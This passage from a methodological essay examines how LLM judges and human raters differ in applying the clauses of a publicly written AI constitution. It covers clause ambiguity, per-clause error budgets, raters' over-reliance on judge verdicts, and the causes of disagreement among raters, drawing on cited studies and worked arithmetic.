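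Other clauses depend on context or local knowledge. Clause 47 favours the response that is "as law abiding as possible", and the law varies with where the user lives. Clause 14 concerns accessibility for people with disabilities, and a blind user may know that a table will be useless with a screen reader. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed fairly well on explicit signals such as whether a response refused a request, and much less on safety and cultural sensitivity. Human labels can help with clauses like these if the raters have the knowledge the judge lacks.

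Finally, a clause may rarely apply. Clause 36 favours the response with "the least jealousy towards humans". If the software draws clauses at random, about 133 of 10,000 comparisons fall under it, and in nearly all of them neither response will show any jealousy. The judge and the rater must each pick one anyway, so they will disagree about half the time. A team that only counted disagreements would conclude that clause 36 was one of the hardest in the constitution and spend much of its budget there. The team should first remove the comparisons to which the clause doesn't apply, though this may leave too few to estimate an error rate.

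Models do not fully agree on which comparisons a principle applies to. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), six models applied 60 principles that models had extracted from preference data. Pairs of models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both classed it as applicable, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which response it favoured.

### How much of the difficulty comes from the wording?

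Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for situations that written rules fail to settle. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

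Twelve leading models answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

The models came from four companies with different aims, so differences in their behaviour do not prove that the rules are unclear. Zhang and colleagues therefore had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models against the Model Spec. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

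In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 found no falsehoods in it and passed it. Claude 4 Sonnet marked it as breaking the rule about factual accuracy because it left out well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the Spec rather than to oversights.

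They also found that all five OpenAI models broke the Spec in 9.7% of the scenarios where those models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. They take this as a sign that the Spec contradicts itself in such scenarios, so that no response can satisfy it. Their examples are persuasive, but the percentages come from the majority verdict of the same three judges, who often disagreed. And because models wrote the requests to force a trade-off, the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary prompts expose such contradictions.

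One of their examples shows a problem specific to comparisons. A user wanted to build weapons for self-defence from household items. Every model refused, but only some suggested safe alternatives. The judge found that all the responses complied with the Spec. A rule that only sets a minimum standard gives a judge no reason to prefer one acceptable response to another.

The best evidence that wording itself causes disagreement is still the rewriting experiment by He and colleagues, in which disagreement fell by between 72% and 95% for each of the five rules they rewrote. They chose those five because one judge's verdicts on them varied most with the instructions it received, so a typical rule would have less room to improve. But disagreement was common across the constitution. When five different models applied 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution, at least one model dissented in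 more than half of the scenarios for 20 of the rules. For two rules, one on universal equality and one on acting solely for humanity's benefit, the share was over 85%.

### How much accuracy varies from rule to rule

When models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but measuring how often models are wrong requires human labels. The closest study to clause-based routing is *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the retailer Wayfair. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with and without reasoning, on checking product photos against 11 rules. Without reasoning, the model matched human reviewers on 99.0% of photos for the rule that no person should appear, but on only 68.1% for the rule that the product should be the main focus. The two versions never failed on the same photo for the six objective rules, but they both failed on 6.3% to 17.4% of photos for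 the five subjective ones.

Lyu and colleagues trained a router to predict failures for each rule and for the whole photo. The router sent whole photos to reviewers and used the rule-level predictions only to diagnose problems. With 21.7% of photos under review, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 82.8%. A simpler router that used the models' stated confidence reached 82.0% with 20.0% under review, so the extra predictions added little or nothing to accuracy. The study also counts every reviewed photo as correct, which overstates the benefit of review most for the subjective rules, where reviewers are most likely to disagree.

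Judgements about chatbot responses vary at least as much. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a group of judges rated 300 samples of model behaviour for several traits. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. A judge could therefore be much less reliable on a clause about deferring to the user than on one about caution.

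*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a similar range for empathy. Across 21 criteria, agreement between experts and models ran from 0.17 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Kim also works out how to divide human reviews among criteria. In one example, two criteria have 500 items each, and a judge's ratings explain 80% of the variation in human ratings on the first and 30% on the second. The cheapest design that is as precise as 200 human ratings needs 33 on the first criterion and 61 on the second.

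Dividing the reviews unevenly saved at most 12.9% compared with sampling both criteria at the same rate, and barely 2% when the gap between them was moderate. But Kim's aim is to estimate the average human rating, which requires some reviews from every criterion, and correcting labels may not. In the two-clause example, any human label on A is expected to do harm, so the whole budget should go to B. The choice between A and B makes a difference of 27 errors.

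*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) also treats parts of a dataset, such as adversarial or safety-related prompts, differently, but its method is for choosing where to add another LLM judge rather than a human rater.

### Finding the hard clauses

A team can start with signals that need no human labels. It can have several models apply each clause to the same few hundred comparisons and measure how often they disagree. Or it can vary one model's instructions for reading the clause and see how much its judgments change. These methods may pick out different clauses. He et al. ranked the same 56 rules both ways, and the five rules that models disagreed on most did not overlap with the five that varied most under different instructions. The first five included rules on universal equality and on caution, and the second five included rules on privacy and on long-term risks to humanity.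 A team should probably run both tests, since neither takes raters' time.

To measure conflict between clauses, the team can have the judge apply every clause to each comparison in a sample, instead of one clause per comparison, and count how often each pair of clauses favours different responses. This also shows how rarely some clauses apply.

The public can also rate the wording. In the *Beyond Preferences* (2026) survey, participants judged whether a principle was clear, broadly applicable, and feasible for an AI to act on. Adding such questions to the original vote would take little extra effort. But two people who understand "balanced" differently will both rate clause 23 as perfectly clear if each has only ever thought of one meaning.

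A pilot of human labels can estimate the judge's error rate on each clause, but small pilots are imprecise. Suppose a team collects 10 labels per clause and flags any clause where the judge and rater disagree three or more times. If raters were perfect, this would flag about 83% of clauses like B, where the judge errs 40% of the time, and 7% of clauses like A, where it errs 10% of the time.

Raters' own mistakes blur the difference. If the judge errs at rate j and raters err independently at rate e, they disagree at the rate

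j(1 − e) + (1 − j)e.

With e at 15%, the judge and the raters disagree on 22% of comparisons under A and 43% under B. The pilot would still flag 88% of clauses like B, but also 38% of clauses like A. If 65 of the 75 public clauses were like A, the pilot would wrongly flag about 25 of them as difficult. It would also need 750 labels, ten for each of the 75 clauses, which is more than the 500 in the earlier project.

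That project could use the free signals to choose 15 suspect clauses, use 150 labels to pilot them, and keep 350 for the worst of them. The pilot labels under a hard clause can replace the judge's. The pilot should also include a few clauses on which all the models agree, because the models can all misread a clause in the same way.

### The price of a guarantee for each clause

A team might want more than a better use of its budget. It might want to promise the public that the judge's error rate is below 10% under every clause, with 90% confidence in each case. By the test described in the previous section, each clause then needs at least 22 human-labelled comparisons on which the team accepts the judge's label, even if the judge gets them all right (0.9²² is just under 0.1). For the 75 clauses in the constitution that Huang and colleagues published, that makes

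22 × 75 = 1,650 labels,

more than three times the project's budget before anyone has corrected a single routed comparison.

This is the minimum number of labels, and it allows no errors, so a good judge would often fail. A judge with a true error rate of 5% has only a 32% chance of making no errors in 22 labels, so it would fail on about 51 of the 75 clauses even though it met the target on all of them. Allowing one error per clause raises the requirement to 38 labels. If the judge keeps only the half of the comparisons it is confident about, the team has to collect about 44 labels per clause, or 3,300 in all, to get 22 per clause that count.

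The 1,650 labels also wouldn't support the claim that every clause meets the target. Each test has nearly a 10% chance of passing a clause whose error rate is just over 10%. If all 75 clauses had that error rate, about seven would pass by chance. To have 90% confidence in all 75 together, a team could divide the permitted 10% risk evenly among them. Each clause would then need 63 labels with no errors, for a total of 4,725, nearly half of the 10,000 comparisons.

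Grouping clauses by topic reduces the number of labels needed. The public constitution has several clauses on misinformation and accuracy, several on hatred and discrimination, and several on courtesy. Ten such groups would need at least 220 labels. The other clauses in a group could still mask a bad one, but it would make up a larger share of the group than of the whole constitution. A team could keep the clauses it suspects most out of the groups and test them separately.

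### Rewriting the clause instead

Human labels correct only the comparisons people read, while a clearer clause affects every comparison under it. In the two-clause example, people could label all 100 comparisons under clause B. If the project were 100 times larger, the same 100 labels would remove 25 of the 4,000 errors under that clause. A new wording that halved the judge's error rate would remove 2,000.

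*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed definitions of each content category reduced disagreement among models by a factor of up to 57. Models also followed the definitions more faithfully than human annotators, who tended to rely on intuition. The paper concludes that people should write the definitions and deal with the remaining disagreements, rather than label conversations one by one.

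That division of labour is reasonable for a company that wrote its own rules and knows what it meant by them. With a public clause, the annotators' intuition may be closer than the detailed text to what the voters meant. Judges can agree perfectly on a definition that the public would reject, and He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee fidelity to the rule-maker's intent. Narrower wording also leaves out many comparisons that a general principle would have covered, although *C3AI* cites earlier work in which specific principles were better at steering the finer details of behaviour.

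To test the new wording, raters can label 50 comparisons under the original clause, and the team can check whether the new wording makes the judge agree with them more often. With 50 labels, a rise in agreement from 60% to 85% would be clear, while a rise from 60% to 65% could easily be chance. If the team drafts the new wording from the same 50 comparisons, it will overestimate the improvement.

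Deciding who may change the text is harder. Huang and colleagues already merged and reworded the public's statements, though they tried to alter them as little as possible. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which it treats as logically equivalent, may attract different levels of support. A clause that only just reached the cut-off for the public constitution might have missed it if worded differently.

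*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule, and the comparison with legislation suggests when human judgment is needed. Government agencies often issue guidance on a vague statute without asking the legislature to vote again, but courts can review that guidance, and the legislature leaves a record of its intent. The public constitution has no such review, and He and colleagues note that constitutional AI keeps no comparable record.

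Adding labelled examples to the judge's instructions is closer to guidance, since the clause keeps the wording the public approved. The examples still determine what the clause means, so the participants or people like them should provide the labels, and the developer should publish the labelled examples. Rewording the clause is closer to amending it, so the new wording should go back to a vote.

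Such a vote need not be expensive. Huang and colleagues, whose participants cast an average of 34 votes each, suggest that future projects could ask participants to judge a model's behaviour in particular cases. For clause 23, a team could show 200 participants the two responses about a universal basic income and ask which one better follows the clause. If 80% chose the response that weighs the evidence, the team could add that response to the judge's instructions as an example. If the vote split 55 to 45, the public would have approved the clause without agreeing on what it required, and any clearer wording would favour one reading.

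## Are people more accurate than the judge on the comparisons it finds hard?

Human labels raise accuracy only if people do better than the judge on the routed comparisons, however those are chosen. In the most thorough test, which concerned facts, people did better by about 11 percentage points. With public principles the margin could be smaller or even negative, because comparisons that are hard for a judge are often hard for people too. The margin also depends on what raters see while they work.

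### A test on 1,918 sentences

For *Human-AI Complementarity*, a team at Google DeepMind collected 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority view became the reference label.

The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and on average about 33 of the attempts passed a format check. The most common verdict among them became the judge's label, and the share of attempts that gave that verdict became its confidence. Repeated runs were a poor guide to errors in several of the tests described earlier, but here accuracy rose steadily with confidence, perhaps because each run did its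 own searches and could find different evidence.

The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, and the team did not select them for fact-checking skill. They did not see the judge's output, and they gave an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Single ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and the majority rating matched it 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). The judge matched it more often than either, at 87.7%.

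But on the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human labels for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, the 1.6-point gain that the formula gave earlier.

The judge made about 236 errors, 111 of them in the routed set. Perfect raters would have corrected all 111 and brought accuracy to 93.5%. The crowd added a net 30 correct labels, a little over a quarter of the possible gain.

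The gain would probably be smaller on a new dataset, because the team picked the 0.62 threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on these sentences. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the judge alone, and 0.62 worked again when the team collected new ratings of the same sentences.

The gain took about 1,540 human ratings, 5.5 for each of the 280 sentences, or 51 for every extra correct label. Most of that work came from having several people rate each sentence. In a later wave, single ratings were right on 67.3% of the routed sentences, which amounts to 19 extra correct labels from 280 ratings, or one for every 15 ratings.

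With a judge and raters like these, a project that can collect 500 ratings could expect about 34 extra correct labels from rating 500 comparisons once each, but only about 10 from rating 91 comparisons an average of 5.5 times each. Repeated ratings make more sense when few comparisons are hard enough to route, or when a single rater is no better than the judge.

### Showing raters the judge's work

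The team then tested whether the judge could help the raters. It ran ten experiments with different people in each, an average of about 72 per experiment. One group worked without assistance. Most of the others saw some combination of the judge's search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The table shows the accuracy of single ratings on the 280 routed sentences.

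| What raters saw | All sentences | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the judge's verdict and reasoning were very accurate when the judge was right, but they also repeated many of its errors. They over-relied on it, meaning that when the judge was wrong, they were less accurate than they would have been without its help. The team had warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. Also showing the judge's confidence didn't prevent over-reliance, even though that confidence was low for all of these sentences. Raters who saw only the verdict and the confidence over-relied on them too.

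Evidence without a verdict was the only help that significantly raised accuracy overall. It raised accuracy when the judge was right and didn't lower it when the judge was wrong, probably because the quotations were often useful even where the judge drew the wrong conclusion from them. Search results alone made little difference. Another group saw two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a debate, and scored 64.9%. They didn't over-rely on the judge, but they had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

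Routing itself makes verdicts less helpful. Let a be the share of sentences on which the judge is right. From the table, the full output with the verdict changes a rater's accuracy by roughly

14.7a − 16.5(1 − a)

points, while evidence changes it by

8.0a + 2.5(1 − a).

If these effects were the same across the whole dataset, where a is 0.877, the full output would add about 11 points and evidence about 7. On the routed set, where a is 0.605, the full output adds 2 or 3 points and evidence about 6. The two help equally when the judge is right about 74% of the time. If a judge were right on only half of the routed comparisons, showing its reasoning and verdict would lower the raters' accuracy by about a point. A team that tested its rating interface on ordinary comparisons could therefore choose the wrong kind of help for the hard ones.

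The team collected more ratings with evidence, an average of 6.42 per sentence, to see how much it could improve the finished dataset. The majority rating was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. However, this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the rise from 89.3% may have come from practice.

Practice seems to have helped raters a great deal by the next wave. Without any help, single ratings were now right on 74.1% of the routed sentences, up from 67.3%, a slightly larger gain than evidence had produced. Routing to these unassisted raters gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% with only 3.61 ratings per sentence. Adding evidence gave 90.5%, which was not significantly different. Showing raters the judge's full output, including its confidence, now reduced the accuracy of single ratings from 74.1% to 70.0%.

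Paying raters for accuracy helped less. The team offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Unassisted raters were 68.9% accurate on the routed sentences with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus seemed to help unassisted raters on the sentences the judge got wrong, but it did not stop assisted raters from following the judge's errors. A project with a small budget may improve accuracy more by keeping the same raters and letting them practise than by offering new raters a bonus.

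### What other studies of people and AI found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, combining people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect of −0.23 in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The combination gained 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better.

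In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI's advice. In the same experiments, the AI was also right 73% of the time at classifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

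With routing, the rater no longer makes that decision. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the meta-analysis provides very little evidence about routing. Its main finding still fits the fact-checking results. On the dataset as a whole, the judge did better than people, and people with its help never did better than the judge alone. People improved the results only when routing selected sentences on which they were better than the judge.

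The meta-analysis also found that explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this average hides the effect of feedback. They reanalysed the same 74 papers, only 10 of which included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without feedback, the effect was −0.31. When they received both, it was 0.30, though the interval included zero. No study had varied feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

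A routing project that already has a calibration set could easily add feedback for raters. New raters could practise on some of those comparisons and see the panel's choice after each one. The team would need to use comparisons on which the panel clearly agreed, since otherwise it would be training raters to imitate a narrow majority.

A strong judge leaves reviewers much less to correct, even where it is least confident. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a model that extracted data from clinical trial documents. Two experts divided up the 40 items in which the model was least confident and upheld its decision on 35. They also upheld all 24 decisions in a random sample. Low confidence did help locate errors, but reviewing 40 items led to only 5 corrections. The experts were reviewing the model's decisions rather than labelling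 from scratch, so they may have deferred to it on some of the 35.

Help can also direct a reviewer's attention without suggesting an answer. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) tested visual cues that show people where a model is unsure about the position of objects in an image. The cues helped most where the model was least reliable. The equivalent for a chatbot comparison might be to highlight the passages on which repeated runs of the judge disagreed, without showing which response each run preferred.

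### From facts to public principles

A sentence about algae is true or false whatever the raters think, but when the public wrote the clause being applied, the public's reading of it may be the standard. *Human-AI Complementarity* similarly describes preferences as an area where people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. That is a good reason to expect people to add something, but it applies to the public as a group. A routed comparison goes to one person or a handful, and an individual can be a poor guide to what the group thinks.

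*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared how closely individual people and AI models matched average human ratings. In the study, 555 Americans rated how appropriate behaviours were in particular situations, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. Each of the 555 combinations of behaviour and situation had about 40 ratings. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

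The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they were predicting an average while the participants were giving their own views. But a routing project would also treat one person's view as an estimate of the public's. If the aim is to match the public's average view, a good judge could be more accurate than a single rater, even on a question of values.

The models also made systematic errors, and they tended to make the same ones. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people's average rating was 6.43. A small panel would catch an error that large. The typical uncertainty in the study's averages implies that individual ratings varied by about 2 points, so the mean of five people's ratings would usually fall within about a point of the public's average. Such cases are hard to route to the panel, because models that share a mistake will not disagree about it and may show little uncertainty.

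Those ratings concerned everyday manners. Applying a written rule to a text is closer to applying a clause, and crowd raters may be no better than the judge at that either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared how 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers applied the same written instructions to political texts, for instance to decide whether a text used moral rhetoric. All the models except the oldest agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than recent models did. They also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided the models, so a router that selected those texts would send crowd workers the texts they found hardest.

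How accurate the crowd appears depends on whose reading is treated as correct. The three doctoral students wrote the paper, and there is good reason to prefer trained readers in a study of political texts. For a public constitution, however, the crowd may be closer to the right standard. The low agreement could then mean that ordinary people read the instructions differently or that they read the texts less carefully, and these two problems would need opposite responses.

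Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, also distinguish labels that are mistakes, caused by inattention, tiredness or misunderstood instructions, from valid readings that differ. For example, with the two responses about a universal basic income under clause 23 ("balanced and objective information"), one rater might choose Response A because he thinks balance means equal space for each side. Another might skim Response B, notice only that it ends with a conclusion, and choose A without seeing that B covered both sides. Both raters give the same label, but only the second has misapplied the clause.

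Xu and colleagues separate the two causes by giving a small sample to knowledgeable annotators with no time limit and treating the remaining errors as a sign of ambiguity in the task. A routing project could do the same with 30 or 40 routed comparisons. If unhurried raters choose differently from hurried ones, the project should slow its raters down, but if their choices are much the same, more time will not help.

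People working in haste can miss a lot. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked what a text revealed about its speaker, such as the speaker's sex or diet, in batches of over 10,000 items. The researchers later rechecked items on which people and a model had disagreed. The labels the annotators had applied were nearly always right, but in most categories they had missed many that belonged, often about half. For example, they missed an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which the model had correctly taken as a clue about the speaker. A rater working through hundreds of comparisons could just as easily miss the one condescending phrase that should decide a comparison about respect.

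Showing such a rater the judge's label as a starting point is even riskier on a question of interpretation than on a question of fact. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 crowd workers, who labelled quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston. The New York conversations were about vaccines and local resources, and community workers had written the list of themes. This makes the experiment one of the closest parallels to a public constitution, although the crowd workers were assigning themes, not choosing between responses.

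When annotators worked alone on the New York quotations, the majority view included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, it included 81% to 87%. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this. The annotators were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident. They also failed simple comprehension checks no more often than without suggestions, so the usual way of catching careless raters would not have revealed the problem.

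GPT-4's suggestions changed what the data appeared to show about the community. The majority found 4 quotations in which people based vaccine decisions on data when labeling without the suggestions, and 19 when labeling with them. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average score on a standard accuracy measure, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the independent human labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A routing project that showed raters the judge's label could therefore lose most of the benefit of asking them, and then mistake their agreement for evidence that the judge was right.

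Schroeder and colleagues note that people with ties to the community might resist the suggestions better than crowd workers did. That is a reason to recruit raters from among those who voted on the constitution, but the idea is untested. A safer precaution is to have raters make their own judgement before they see the model's, as annotators did in *WhoSaidIt*.

For clause 23, giving raters evidence without a verdict would mean showing them the text of the clause, the three public statements behind it, and the passages in which each response presents each side of the debate. This would help raters who might otherwise miss a passage, while letting them decide what "balanced" means. The choice of passages could still favour one reading. If the judge takes balance to mean equal space, it may quote the arguments on each side and leave out the trial results that Response B uses to weigh them. Raters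 should therefore always see both full responses as well.

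## What if the human raters disagree as well?

Comparisons that are hard for an AI judge also tend to divide human raters, so a single rater's label is least reliable on the comparisons a router sends to people. When raters disagree, the team has to decide whose judgment counts and how to record the disagreement.

Jung and colleagues checked whether people also disagreed on the comparisons their AI judges declined. They drew 600 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, had three to five people label each one, and measured agreement as the share of raters who chose the majority's response. With a 90% target, that share averaged 0.902 on the comparisons the judges accepted and 0.815 on those they declined. The two groups did not differ significantly in how similar the responses were in length or wording, so the judges were not simply declining pairs that looked alike.

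The gap is larger than it seems, because the majority share among a few raters can't be very low. Even if three raters chose by tossing coins, the average majority share would be 0.75. If every comparison had three raters, these figures would mean that the raters split 2–1 on about 29% of the accepted comparisons and 55% of the declined ones. Two raters picked at random would then agree 80% of the time on accepted comparisons and 63% of the time on declined ones.

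That gives a rough value for a single label. If each rater matches the majority of a much larger panel with probability h, two raters agree with probability

h² + (1 − h)².

This equals 0.63 when h is about 0.75, and 0.80 when h is about 0.89. If h varies between comparisons, its average is lower than these values. One rater would therefore match the larger panel at most about 75% of the time on the comparisons that reach people.

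### Ignorance and disagreement

When a judge predicts a nearly even split, the cause can be epistemic uncertainty (the judge's ignorance) or aleatoric uncertainty (real disagreement among people). Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, proposes a way to tell them apart. The judge predicts the share q of people who would choose Response A. A regression on earlier human labels estimates how many labels that prediction is worth, a number called the trust, λ. If n people have labelled the comparison and c of them chose A, the best estimate of the share is

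m = (λq + c) / (λ + n).

The entropy of this estimate, which is the usual score for routing, is the sum of two parts:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I.

p is the true share among all potential raters, which nobody observes. E[H(p)] is the expected entropy of p and measures disagreement. I is the expected information about p from one more label and measures ignorance. Further labels shrink only I, so it is the part worth paying to reduce.

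Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two comparisons, and each prediction counts as much as five human labels. Nobody has labelled the first comparison, while 20 people have labelled the second and split 10–10. The estimate is 0.5 for both, so both have the maximum entropy of 0.693. But the ignorance part is 0.090 for the first and 0.020 for the second. A router that uses entropy would rank them equally, although a 21st label on the second would barely change its estimate.

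Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice, because their true odds were known. Each die's odds represented how a population splits, and each roll represented one person's label. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra predicted the results of 100 rolls of each die from a description that ranged from uninformative to very informative. The regression model also used up to ten real rolls. Its estimate of ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true spread of outcomes. Its estimate of disagreement correlated at 0.45 with the true spread and −0.12 with the error.

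The judge's stated confidence did not track the accuracy of its predictions. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when the only information was that the die was weighted, though the predictions were equally poor in both cases. With the most informative descriptions, the predictions were almost exact, but confidence averaged only 15.

The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people labelled whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Lail set aside half of the labels to measure the true split, and started each pair with zero to ten of the rest. Each rule then selected a tenth of the pairs for more human labels. The table shows how much those labels reduced the error, which is the total gap between the estimated and true shares.

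| How the rule chose pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| At random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than chance. But counting labels did about as well as ranking by ignorance. The regression had assigned nearly the same trust values to all predictions, so the ignorance ranking depended mostly on the label counts. Lail's planned main comparison, which used a related score, was inconclusive (12.7 against 8.2, and the interval for the difference included zero).

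A routing project usually starts with no human labels on any comparison, so the label counts are all equal. Unless trust varies, Lail's ranking is then nearly the same as ranking by entropy. Trust might well vary under a constitution, since a judge has probably seen far more text about courtesy than about what a blind user needs. Lail notes that no public dataset has both varying familiarity and enough labels to test this. Until one exists, a project could apply the counting rule to clauses, sending the next label to the clause with the fewest.

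### Why raters split

The best-known study of the causes is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They took two sets of comparisons of general chatbot responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had labelled each pair. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in the first set and 24% in the second, even after the team excluded pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The team read samples of these pairs and assigned each one or more causes:

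| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements come from differences in what people want, so more careful rating would not remove them. Asking raters to apply a clause should rule some of them out. For example, someone who applies clause 23 ("balanced and objective information") has no reason to prefer a response just because it is shorter, though raters may still let their tastes influence them.

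A judge's verdict was a poor predictor of disagreement among human raters. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 73.8% of the comparisons that divided people and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. Routing by uncertainty sends people a more divided set of comparisons, but it still leaves many divided ones with the judge.

Later work has questioned what the labels measure. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates real differences in interpretation from lapses of attention and the effects of a forced choice. A rater who thinks both answers are reasonable still has to pick one, so two such raters may pick different answers without disagreeing. The paper suggests letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* adds that some raters form a preference only when asked,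 and others have none and answer anyway.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice. Twenty Malaysians marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support. Chance could account for that figure, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting 65% at random would have produced about 80%. The written reasons are better evidence that several answers can be acceptable. For instance, a person asked when Malaysia became independent could defend 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

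The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic variation from random variation, and a model can learn only the systematic part. A team could roughly estimate the random part by asking a few raters to label the same comparison again a week later. If the raters often contradict themselves, the split between them is weak evidence that the public is divided.

### Whose reading counts?

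MultiPref is unusual because every comparison has labels from two crowd workers and two screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The experts and the crowd still gave different labels on 23.6% of them, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other half the time.

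These differences largely cancelled out in averages, and a ranking of six chatbots was the same whichever group supplied the labels. They don't cancel out in routing, because each human label replaces one particular label from the judge. Jha also found that three open models, acting as judges, agreed with the crowd 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. The same judge can therefore look better or worse depending on whom the team hires, and a team that calibrated on crowd labels would send fewer comparisons to people than if it used expert labels.

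Experts are an obvious choice where a clause calls for trained judgement. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowd workers agreed poorly with experts about empathy (a median of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement) and gave higher ratings than the experts did on 18 of 21 criteria. But in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts disagreed with each other because they followed different clinical philosophies, which averaging their scores could not reconcile.

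Ratings also depend on who the raters are. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved slightly differently. People within each group also disagreed a great deal, so balancing the groups would make a panel more representative, but its members would still disagree.

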